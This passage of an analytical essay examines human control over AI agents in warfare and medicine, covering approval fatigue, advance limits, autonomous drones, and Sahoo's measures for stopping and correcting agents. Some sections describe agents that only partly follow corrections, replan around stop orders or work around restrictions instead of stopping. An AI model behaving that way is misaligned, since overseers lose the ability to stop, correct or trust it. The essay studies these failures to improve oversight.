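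Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives stronger evidence that approving each action achieves little. Users approved 97 per cent of requests for single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

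An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. Anthropic ran this experiment in support of a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose than if they had been working on their own projects. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

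Fewer approvals can therefore mean a different kind of control. A programmer who rejects a bad plan and then interrupts the agent twice may influence the result more than one who clicks "approve" 200 times. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people use their judgement when a request contains a real choice. But interrupting works only if the person is watching and there is still time. Programmers can undo most mistakes in code, but an officer who relies on interrupting strikes instead of approving each one loses control over any strike she notices too late. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

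### More reviewers or fewer proposals

Hiring more reviewers is the most direct remedy. It shortens the queue and may also help people stay alert. A lone reviewer of the eight agents reaches her fiftieth proposal in just over an hour, while four reviewers sharing the work each take more than four hours. It is unknown whether reviewers in targeting would decline at the same point as Anthropic's testers, but an army could find out by inserting test cases. More reviewers also cost more money, and armies often buy the agents to save staff.

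An organisation can also reduce the number of proposals. A reviewer who is busy 60 per cent of the time can spend three minutes on each of 12 proposals an hour, so the eight agents could send only 12 of their 48. If an agent chooses which 36 to hold back, the reviewer has a manageable workload but does not see most of the decisions, as happened to the officer at the warehouse with her 200 leads. It would be safer to give the agents fewer tasks. That requires a commander who accepts fewer targets, and the sources who described Israel's campaign remembered a demand for more.

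Sorting proposals by risk lets the same reviewers spend more time on the risky ones. Suppose software marks eight of the 48 proposals as risky. Two reviewers, each busy 60 per cent of the time, could give those eight six and a half minutes each and the other 40 half a minute each. This works well if the sorting is reliable, but Anthropic's automated check missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands. With the same miss rate, about one dangerous proposal in nine would get only half a minute of review.

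Reviewers also need the right measure of risk. Meyer reports that Israeli officers spent only seconds on most of Lavender's names, partly because the people were of such low importance. A suspect's rank indicates how much the army gains by killing him, but it is a poor guide to whether he is the right man or how many relatives are in the house. Those names needed more scrutiny, also because the case for bombing a junior suspect at home is weaker to begin with.

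Finally, a minimum review time could keep the approve button locked for, say, three minutes. This would have made PxDx's batches impossible. It would also expose a shortage of staff, because the lone reviewer could approve only 20 proposals an hour and her commander would see the backlog. However, a reviewer may spend the three minutes on something else. The lock should apply only to approving a strike, because she should be able to refuse one immediately. It would be dangerous in triage, where a delay can harm patients.

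### When delay costs lives

Military leaders have a serious argument against slowing down. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). He wants commanders to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A launcher that escapes during a review may fire at a city. Iran's launches fell sharply after the first four days, and Israel reported that 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth. Park thinks Iran may also have been saving its missiles, and that strikes on its leaders may have disrupted its command, so speed was at most one cause of the fall.

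The strength of this argument depends on how likely the target is to move. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of proposed strikes were wrong, a wrong strike killed four civilians on average and an escaped launcher killed one person. Suppose a three-minute review catches half of the wrong strikes and rejects no right ones. It then prevents one death for every ten proposals. The delay causes as many deaths if slightly more than one launcher in ten drives away during those three minutes, so the review saves lives on balance only below that rate.

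Some of the delay comes from understaffing. With three reviewers for the eight agents, a proposal spends longer in the queue than under review. Adding a fourth reviewer removes most of that wait without shortening any review. An army worried about speed therefore has a reason to add reviewers before it cuts the time they spend on each proposal.

The argument is weakest for buildings. The school in Minab was in a fixed location, and although a surprise attack has to hit many places at once, planners can check a long-standing list in the months before it. Removing one doubtful building from a list of 1,000 would have made very little difference to the campaign. An incoming missile, however, would land before even one reviewer could finish reading, so adding reviewers would not help. Any human judgement about whether to fire at it has to come earlier.

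## Setting limits in advance and letting agents act

An officer who has no time to judge each act can decide beforehand what an agent may do without asking. An air defence crew does this when it switches a gun to automatic, and the commander in the launcher case did it weeks before the strike. Deciding early gives people time to consult lawyers and engineers and to change their minds, but they have to decide about situations they cannot yet see.

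### The limits a person can set

A limit on target type restricts what a weapon may attack. In practice, a weapon limited to rocket launchers can attack anything its software labels a rocket launcher, which could include a crop sprayer.

Limits on area and duration together restrict what the weapon can encounter. Suppose a civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for a launcher drives through a certain valley once every ten hours on average. A drone that hunts there for one hour has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting one. Over eight hours, the chance rises to about 55 per cent. Doubling the area has much the same effect as doubling the time, if the traffic is similar. The commander's knowledge of the valley is also more likely to go out of date during a longer mission.

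A cap on the number of engagements doesn't prevent the first mistake, but it limits how many times the weapon can repeat it. Software that mistakes one crop sprayer for a launcher will probably do the same with the next sprayer of that model. With a cap of one, a person sees the result before the weapon can attack again.

The commander can also require the software to ask a person under certain conditions, for example when its confidence is below 95 per cent or someone comes within 100 metres of the target. This depends on the software detecting the condition and on a working radio link, so she also has to decide what the weapon does if nobody answers. Holding fire will let some launchers escape, but if the weapon attacks anyway, an enemy can remove the safeguard by jamming the link.

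Outlook India notes that a person may activate a weapon using a general target profile without knowing which object it will hit or when. The UN experts' report allows for this indirect control. But for the decision to count as the commander's, she should at least know what kinds of outcome her limits permit and be willing to accept each of them.

Engineers might tell a commander how often a drone's software mistakes crop sprayers for launchers, and she might approve a one-hour patrol anyway because the harvest is over. If the drone then destroys a sprayer, she took that risk and can answer for it. If nobody told her about the errors, she never made a decision about sprayers, even though she signed an order with the same limits.

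### Two attacks in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that flew that day sent no radio signals. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas alone would prove little, because a drone can also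 follow a preprogrammed route.

The onboard computer is stronger evidence. It was an unencrypted Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars. On it, investigators found images of the terrain for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

Other reports of such drones came before the attack. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on such drones three days before the three people died.

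The evidence is good that Russia was sending drones over the city that could choose targets by themselves, but it is weaker on what this drone had chosen in its last seconds. The reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal strike. The investigators and officials are nearly all from one side of the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

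Operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, The Insider reports, and the software was supposed to find the exact spot to hit. The drone crashed on the way, so neither choice led directly to the deaths. The software's choice of a propane tank explains very little about them, and a pilot could have flown the drone into the same wall. But anyone who sends explosives low over apartment buildings can foresee a crash, so the operators' decision to send the drone accounts for the deaths fairly well.

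The defenders have since exploited the limit on target type by propping up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. If that works, a drone may arrive and fail to recognise any tank, and no operator can then tell it what to do.

The Ukrainian case is older and rests on much less evidence. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says that around mid-2024 his side sent ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" to an area near Chasiv Yar. With no communications link, the drones used AI to search for targets and attacked what they found, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of the drone, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

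There is no public video of the attack. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports that piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". An inspection like this can show that people died, but at a busy front it can hardly establish which weapon killed them. Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

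Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, gives the claim some support. He told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, though he may have meant the same test. He also said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Ukraine's rules still require a person to make the final decision to strike. Danylo Polozhukho, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that his unit's drones can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last metres, but that an operator is always involved.

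The Russian case is better documented because some of the drones came down intact with readable computers. In the Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako warns that weapons without a link to an operator may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check whether an attack was lawful and easy to deny a crime.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the deaths near Chasiv Yar clearly followed from a human decision. He expected the drones to kill everyone they found in the area, which would have included any surrendering soldier, medic or farmer who happened to be there. The law protects all three, so a decision made in advance can be entirely a person's own and still be unlawful.

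### Writing intent into the software

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Annett and Giordano argue that human intent should guide AI agents well before an AI asks a person to approve a strike. By then, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the person only a narrow set of options. But requiring approval at every step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose that engineers instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weightings that apply to everything the agents do.

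They describe this with an idea from signal processing, treating an agent's behaviour, A(ƒ), as a spectrum. The low frequencies stand for slow-changing things such as the commander's intent and the policy constraints. The high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens some parts of the spectrum and weakens others, roughly as an equaliser does with sound. The result, S(ƒ), is what the agents actually do. People control the agents by setting W, which may vary with the mission, the acceptable risk and the circumstances.

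The diagnosis is convincing, and the farmyard example supports it, since most of what went wrong there happened before the major saw anything. Annett and Giordano only outline the remedy, however. They do not say how to measure the frequency of a decision, and they report no test.

The metaphor also works poorly for the events that matter most. "Do not strike if a civilian arrives" is a lasting rule, but a civilian on a motorcycle can turn in at a gate within seconds. A weighting that dampens quick reactions to keep the agents on mission might dampen the reaction that would save the rider. To avoid this, somebody would have to recognise in advance which quick reactions serve the lasting rule, and that is most of the original problem.

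People who set weightings also have to put numbers on judgements they normally leave open. Suppose, in a much simpler version, that destroying a launcher is worth 10 points and the software subtracts a penalty for each expected civilian death. If it expects 0.5 deaths, a penalty of 10 per death leaves 5 points and the strike goes ahead, while a penalty of 30 leaves minus 5 and the agents hold fire. A commander choosing between 10 and 30 makes a more explicit moral decision than most commanders ever do, and lawyers can examine it. But she makes it once for every strike the agents will consider, and she may not realise what the number implies until she sees a particular case.

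In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano write that risk rises more when human engagement weakens than when autonomy grows. Their own model risks weakening that engagement, because officers who have written their intent into the system have less to do while it runs and may pay less attention.

### Matching an AI to a medic

Limits define what an agent may do, but the agent still has to choose among the permitted actions. DARPA's In the Moment programme tried to make an AI choose as a particular person would. It began with battlefield triage, where even experts disagree about the right answer.

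*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Researchers usually try to earn trust by reducing a system's error rate. DARPA wanted to know whether people would also delegate more readily to an AI that shared their priorities, and planned to score how closely the AI's priorities matched theirs.

The researchers first profile the medic by giving her dilemmas. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured four attributes:

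- how far she gives lower priority to patients who are to blame for what happened
- how far she favours members of her own unit
- how much weight she gives to her own safety
- whether she searches for more casualties or stays with the ones she has

The software then has to reproduce that profile. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the contractor Kitware, explains the company's method. A language model scores each option on the attributes, and a separate statistical model uses the scores to make the recommendation. As a simplified example, suppose a comrade and a stranger have similar wounds. On a scale from 0 to 1 for favouring one's own unit, treating the comrade first scores 0.9 and treating the stranger first scores 0.2. The software recommends treating the comrade first if the medic's profile is 0.8, and the stranger first if it is 0.3.

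McVay and colleagues tested whether matching an AI to a person affects that person's trust in it. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Each participant answered the dilemmas, then saw decisions by AIs that were matched to them, deliberately mismatched or not adjusted. Participants rated how much they trusted each AI and chose which they would rather delegate to.

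Closer matches earned more trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. The effect on delegation looks larger. Participants who delegated chose the matched AI over the unadjusted one in 85 per cent of cases. This figure leaves out people who would not delegate and compares one AI with another, so it does not show that medics would rather have an AI decide than decide themselves. McVay and colleagues also found that the profiles predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including whom participants treated first and whom they evacuated.

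According to Kitware, DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60 per cent in the first phase to 85 per cent in the second, which deals with cybersecurity. This is a strange goal, because people already follow poor advice too readily, and a medic may trust an AI because it shares her loyalties, without learning whether it can recognise internal bleeding.

British researchers ran their own trials with the programme's tools in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 account from Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, describes the set-up but gives no results. Medics first worked through scenarios on a desktop computer, which recorded their priorities, and then through a simulated mass-casualty event in virtual reality. The researchers also looked at how medics weighed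 the length and quality of the life a patient might have left. The medics then reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. The researchers told them only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI, matched or mismatched to them.

Keeping the AI secret made sense experimentally, because participants' general opinion of machines could have masked the effect of shared priorities. But it means the trials don't measure consent to an AI's decisions. A medic who hands over to someone she believes is a colleague assumes that he can notice things she never mentioned and that he will have to live with the result. If she would have refused to delegate to software, her answer is weak evidence about how to use it in the field.

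### Whose decision is it?

An AI that ranks casualties exactly as a medic would seems to carry out her decision, at least if she chose to use it. She may be busy treating someone else, and without the AI, who gets the next helicopter would depend on a stranger's priorities or on no one's. People accept something similar when they name a relative to make medical choices for them if they lose consciousness.

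But sharing someone's values is different from carrying out her decision. If two medics have identical priorities and one of them amputates a leg, the other has not decided anything. The AI's ranking could be hers if she authorised the AI, knew roughly how it would choose and could have refused. Matching values help her know how it will choose, but they cannot replace her authorisation, which the British participants could not give.

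An AI matched to a medic's values can still rank patients wrongly if it has the facts wrong. If it misses a man's internal bleeding, it will rank him where the medic would rank a lightly injured man. She would reject that ranking as soon as she felt his cold skin, even though it follows her priorities exactly.

A harder problem is that a profile records what a person tends to do, and people sometimes decide against their own tendencies. A medic may want to treat her friends first, recognise that this is unfair and go to the stranger. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. The British researchers asked about loyalty when injuries were comparable, so the medics' answers did not necessarily break that rule. But software that has learned a preference for comrades might also apply it when the stranger's wound is slightly worse. The medic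 could have noticed her bias and corrected it, whereas the AI would act on the preference every time, perhaps across several hundred casualties.

For this reason, an army should not simply copy whatever profile it measures. It could show each medic her profile and let her correct it before anyone uses it. The profile would then be closer to a decision, because she would have considered and endorsed her priorities. The army should also forbid some preferences for everyone.

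### Acne treatment in Utah

Utah is testing advance limits on a much less dangerous problem. In October 2026 the state let an AI from Nolla Health begin issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

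The scheme therefore starts with humans making the final decisions and gives this up in stages as evidence accumulates. An AI that made a serious error with 3 per cent of patients would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through its first 100 patients without a serious error. By the same reasoning, 500 patients without a serious error rules out error rates above about 0.6 per cent. That limit is reasonable for creams but would be much too high for a drug that can kill.

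The weekly sample is more useful for confirming that the AI is working normally than for finding a new fault. Suppose the AI treats 400 patients a week, an update makes it treat four of them wrongly each week, and the physician checks 20 at random. She has a less than one in five chance of seeing any of the four in a given week, and would need about a month of checks for a better than even chance of seeing an error.

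The short list makes this tolerable because it keeps the possible harm small even if the AI misjudges a patient in a way nobody predicted, for example by mistaking another disease for acne. Unlike a rule to consult a doctor in unusual cases, the list does not depend on the AI recognising that a case is unusual.

Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. This covers more drugs but delegates less in one respect, because a clinician has already chosen the drug for each patient and the AI continues that decision. For new acne prescriptions after the first 100 patients, doctors have approved the list and the procedure, but no doctor has decided that the individual patient should have the prescribed cream.

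Armies could copy the stages in exercises, where agents propose strikes that nobody carries out. They would find the later reviews harder to copy in war, because a strike cannot be undone, whereas a patient can stop using a cream when the physician finds a mistake. Investigators also often cannot establish who was in a building when it was hit.

### Situations nobody decided

The best argument for setting limits in advance is that people may judge better when they decide ahead of time. The commander had a legal adviser and as much time as he needed, while the major had four minutes and a summary. Claude Code's users likewise reject its plans far more often than its individual actions. Limits also still apply when the officer on watch is tired, and an outsider can read them and object before anyone is hurt.

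No list of limits covers every situation. Suppose that at midnight a commander sends out a drone without a radio link to destroy launchers in a certain valley for the next three hours. At half past twelve the two sides agree on a local truce. At two the drone finds and attacks a launcher whose crew are outside socializing with soldiers from the other side. The launcher was a permitted target in the permitted area at a permitted time, so the drone broke the truce without anyone having decided to break it.

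A defender of advance control can reply that the commander made a relevant decision when she released a weapon she could not recall, knowing that the situation might change in three hours. That decision is a good reason to hold her responsible for taking the risk. It also partly answers Davidovic's objection that judgement before deployment can be too far removed from the outcome, because the commander could have shortened that distance.

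But accepting a risk is different from judging that these people should die. If human control is meant to ensure safety, accepting the risk may be enough, provided that it is small and somebody has measured it. That is not enough if the purpose is to protect dignity, because nobody considered whether the men with the cigarettes should die.

Commanders have always sent out patrols that they could not reach, and such a patrol might not hear of a truce either. But the soldiers could see the men smoking together and hold their fire for a reason that was not in their orders, and a person would then have made the decision. The drone in this example was looking for launchers, though an agent might also respond to such a scene if its designers had given it the means.

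A catch-all rule, such as "do not attack if anything is unusual", helps only if the software can tell what is unusual. Tighter limits are more dependable. If the commander had authorised thirty minutes instead of three hours, the drone would have stopped searching for targets as the truce began. She would have needed six flights to cover the same period, and before each one somebody would have had to ask whether anything had changed.

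## Stopping and correcting agents in action

If a drone has a working radio link, a person can still recall it after a truce, or call off a strike she has already approved. To do so she has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send the order. Every agent involved then has to obey before the harm becomes irreversible. Her veto works only if

notice + understand + decide + send + obey < time available

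where each word on the left stands for the time that step takes. The time to obey is that of the slowest agent, because one drone that keeps going may be enough to kill someone. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which anyone can prevent the harm.

Suppose in the launcher case the motorcycle turns in at the gate 60 seconds before the weapon's release, and this time the monitoring agent warns the major. She notices the alert after 5 seconds, takes 12 to find the rider in the video, 8 to decide and 3 to send the order, and the execution agent takes 4 to cancel. The total is 32 seconds, so the rider lives. Without the alert, she might spot the motorcycle herself after 35 seconds. If the other steps take as long as before, the total is 62 seconds and the order arrives 2 seconds too late. Her judgement is equally good in both cases, and the outcome depends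 on where an engineer set the alert threshold.

A real case, with no AI agent involved, failed at a different step, the decision to stop firing. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea within about a minute. The cruiser's crew had believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier. The strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on a supposed enemy missile almost at once, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us". But the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). That would have been too late even if there had been a full minute to stop the second missile. The first missile hit its target, whose crew ejected, and the second passed just behind the other jet.

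The provisions on human intervention in the Senate's draft defence bill would have little effect if a weapon leaves less time to intervene than this sum. The times also vary, since an officer with a queue of other proposals will notice a problem later than one watching a single strike.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on the American Patriot air defence system over more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Operators formally had ample power to stop the system, yet Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in fatal accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

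One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery, and the crew fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), or less than ten seconds, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may be measured from different moments.

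Even a full minute was of limited use to the battery crew, because almost everything they could see supported the mistake. The Tornado's descent matched the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered missiles from all over the world although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The aircraft's identification transponder gave no reply because of a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

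The British board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

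Commanders then wanted a second check before a Patriot fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director only wanted to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode, his words amounted to an order to fire. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

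An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. If he is right, the power to abort was useless because nobody noticed the problem. Central Command decided against disciplinary action, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

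The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were poorly matched to the war. The system ran largely automatically and operators had learned to trust it. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in thirty days Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

Trusting the Patriot was so dangerous because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. The system shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one in 20,000. But it had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so two of its eleven engagements, nearly one in five, hit friendly aircraft. An operator could correctly believe that the Patriot almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and still have good reason to doubt the targets it identified.

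Official findings were just as critical of the training. The Army's inquiry, which Hawley quotes, objected to "rote drills" and considered the Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air. Michael Vane, the general who ran the Army's air defence centre, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

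Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on senior procurement officials and defence contractors, whose choices about software development were central to the risk of accidents. Hawley's account partly supports this. Tests before the war had shown that the Patriot misclassified targets, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it.

Giving people more control also had a drawback. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific authorisation for every shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success but still recommended more operator control. When the Army later tested upgraded software, however, Hawley again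 saw errors like those of 2003.

### Sahoo's measures of control

A Patriot operator can fire, hold or abort. People can give an AI agent much more varied orders in ordinary language, and it can misunderstand them or carry them out only in part. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring control over military agents while they work, and lists six ways in which it can weaken:

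- The agent interprets an order differently from how the operator meant it, perhaps because an enemy has planted false information.
- It accepts a correction but replans in a way that changes little.
- It puts its own evidence above the operator's judgement.
- Its minor actions add up to something nobody can reverse.
- The operator's picture of the agent's situation goes out of date.
- One agent's odd behaviour makes the others defensive, and the group stops responding to people.

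Stopping and correcting are each measured from 0 to 1, where 1 means full control. The measure for corrections uses the ratio of actual to intended change. If a commander tells a drone to point its camera away from a house for ten minutes and it does so for four, the ratio is 0.4. To be certified, a system would have to reach 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones.

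The commander sets a budget for irreversible acts. Every action has a score, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for sending an order to release a weapon. The agent adds up the scores and must pause for fresh authorisation when the total reaches the budget. A group of agents also has a shared budget, because many small acts by different agents can together do serious harm.

The overall score equals the lowest of the six measures. If five are at 0.95 and one is at 0.3, the overall score is 0.3, even though the average is 0.84, which would look normal. Between 0.6 and 0.8, people check on the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they must not attack and need permission for each action. Below 0.2, they enter a safe state that people have chosen in advance, such as returning to base, holding position or powering down.

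Sahoo wants software outside the agent to enforce these limits by removing the agent's tools, so that it cannot plan its way around them. This seems justified, since Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In an invented mission that illustrates the score, eight drones watch a contested river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones become confident that an important target is near the crossing. The commander has not endorsed this, and the gap between their beliefs and hers lowers the score to 0.64, so she increases the checks.

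At 28 minutes the commander tells the three drones to disregard the target. Two comply. The third, which has gathered the most false evidence, acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. The score falls to 0.58, and all eight drones are now limited to reversible actions. Five minutes later the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target to neutral and has it rebuild them from sources she has verified. The score rises to 0.71. By 45 minutes, after a scheduled check of all the drones, it has reached 0.86 and normal operations resume.

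This example is only an illustration, since Sahoo stipulated the thresholds and reports no field test. The arithmetic also has two problems. At 28 minutes, Sahoo divides the third drone's ratio of 0.4 by the required 0.6 to get 0.67, but elsewhere in the example uses the ratio undivided. Without the division, the score would have fallen to 0.40, at the edge of the level where drones need permission for every action. The measure of the remaining budget is 0.71 at 33 minutes and cannot rise unless the commander grants more. Without such a grant, which the example doesn't mention, the overall score could not have recovered to 0.86.

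### Can anyone measure control?

Those errors are easy to correct. A more serious problem is that it may be impossible to measure such quantities during an operation. Sahoo acknowledges that all six need calibration against real data.

The correction ratio works best for quantities such as camera time or distance. An order to "be more careful near the school" has no obvious measure, and only the person who gave it knows how much change she wanted. For an order to stop an attack, only a ratio of 1 is good enough, because a lower ratio can pass certification despite a serious failure. If a commander orders ten drones home and nine turn back but the tenth drops its bomb, someone could still report a passing ratio of 0.9.

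Measuring the gap in beliefs would require an operator to state how confident she is about each key question while running the mission. The measure also counts every disagreement as a loss of control, whoever is right. Suppose the major is 90 per cent sure that the vehicle is a launcher, but an agent is only 30 per cent sure because the vehicle looks like a crop sprayer. The gap lowers the score, and resetting the agent's beliefs could erase the doubt that would have prevented a mistake. Sahoo does want agents to flag disagreements and show their evidence, which would give the major a chance to reconsider. An army could go further and let an agent pause a strike when it has doubts, but never start one, however confident it is.

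Adding up irreversible acts is also questionable, because fifty minor moves with a score of 0.1 each use up as much of the budget as five weapon releases. The drones in the example have individual budgets of 5 and only carry out surveillance. An armed drone with the same budget could attack five times before it needed human approval, so weapon releases need their own limit.

Sahoo's most practical idea is to send agents small, harmless orders during a mission, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, and check whether they obey. The agent must not be able to tell these tests from ordinary commands. Sahoo expects an agent to start ignoring minor corrections before it resists major ones. But the third drone resisted because it had strong evidence about a target, and it would have had no similar reason to refuse to turn a sensor. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent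 will stop when it judges that it has good reason to continue.

An enemy could also feed in strange data to lower the score and restrict the drones. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. That would make the thresholds harder for an enemy to exploit, but it would also make the drones' behavior harder for their own operators to predict.

### Stopping several agents at once

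In a team of agents, an order to stop usually passes through the orchestrator, which has to work out what the order means for each of the other agents. Suppose the major calls off the strike on the farmyard. The orchestrator cancels the aircraft's task, but it still has the goal of destroying launchers, so it offers the same vehicle to an artillery unit as a target. The farmyard will still be hit, with a different weapon, even though no agent has disobeyed an order.

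A stop signal that goes directly to every weapon avoids this problem, but the orchestrator must receive the signal too. Otherwise it may detect an idle aircraft and assign it the same task again. Each link also has to be more reliable as the number of agents grows. If each of eight agents obeys in time in 98 per cent of cases, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails to do so is about 15 per cent.

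Some agents will also be acting on outdated instructions. A drone behind a hill may miss an order to hold fire and still act on an approval that is ten minutes old. One remedy is to make approvals expire, for example after a minute, and have the drone confirm that it has the latest order before it fires. Under Sahoo's broader version, an agent that misses a scheduled check may take only reversible actions until it is back in contact.

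The person's information can be out of date as well. An officer may order a drone to turn back because she thinks it has not yet reached a village. If it has already passed the village, her order sends it over the houses again. The Patriot director made a similar mistake. He apparently thought the batteries were in a mode in which his order would have been harmless.

If some agents no longer respond at all, Sahoo proposes isolating them, regrouping the others and then trying to recover the missing ones by direct contact, physical retrieval or deactivation. This may keep a fault from spreading, but an isolated drone can still be armed and in the air.

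### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. A surgical robot that has clamped an artery must keep the clamp closed when someone presses the stop button, because the patient could bleed to death if it opened. Freezing every instrument can also be unsafe, because a blade held still may cut the patient as they breathe. A drone that powers down over a crowd will fall on it. It can hold position only until its battery runs out, and returning to base may take it past friendly air defences, as happened with the Tornado.

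Someone who understands the task therefore has to choose a safe state for each stage beforehand. When several agents share a task, the safe state has to cover their combined work. Suppose one agent in an intensive care unit ends an infusion of a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, and another then starts a new one. If a nurse orders them to stop between the two steps, both agents obey and the patient gets no drug. If a brief overlap is safe, the designers could avoid this by having the second agent start the new infusion before the first ends the old one. Otherwise, a stop order should restart the old infusion.

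The nurse also needs to see what stopping the agents will do at that moment, and may need a choice between stopping them immediately and stopping them at the next safe point. Waiting for a safe point delays the stop, so designers should keep these points close together.

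## Who answers for the decisions of a blended team

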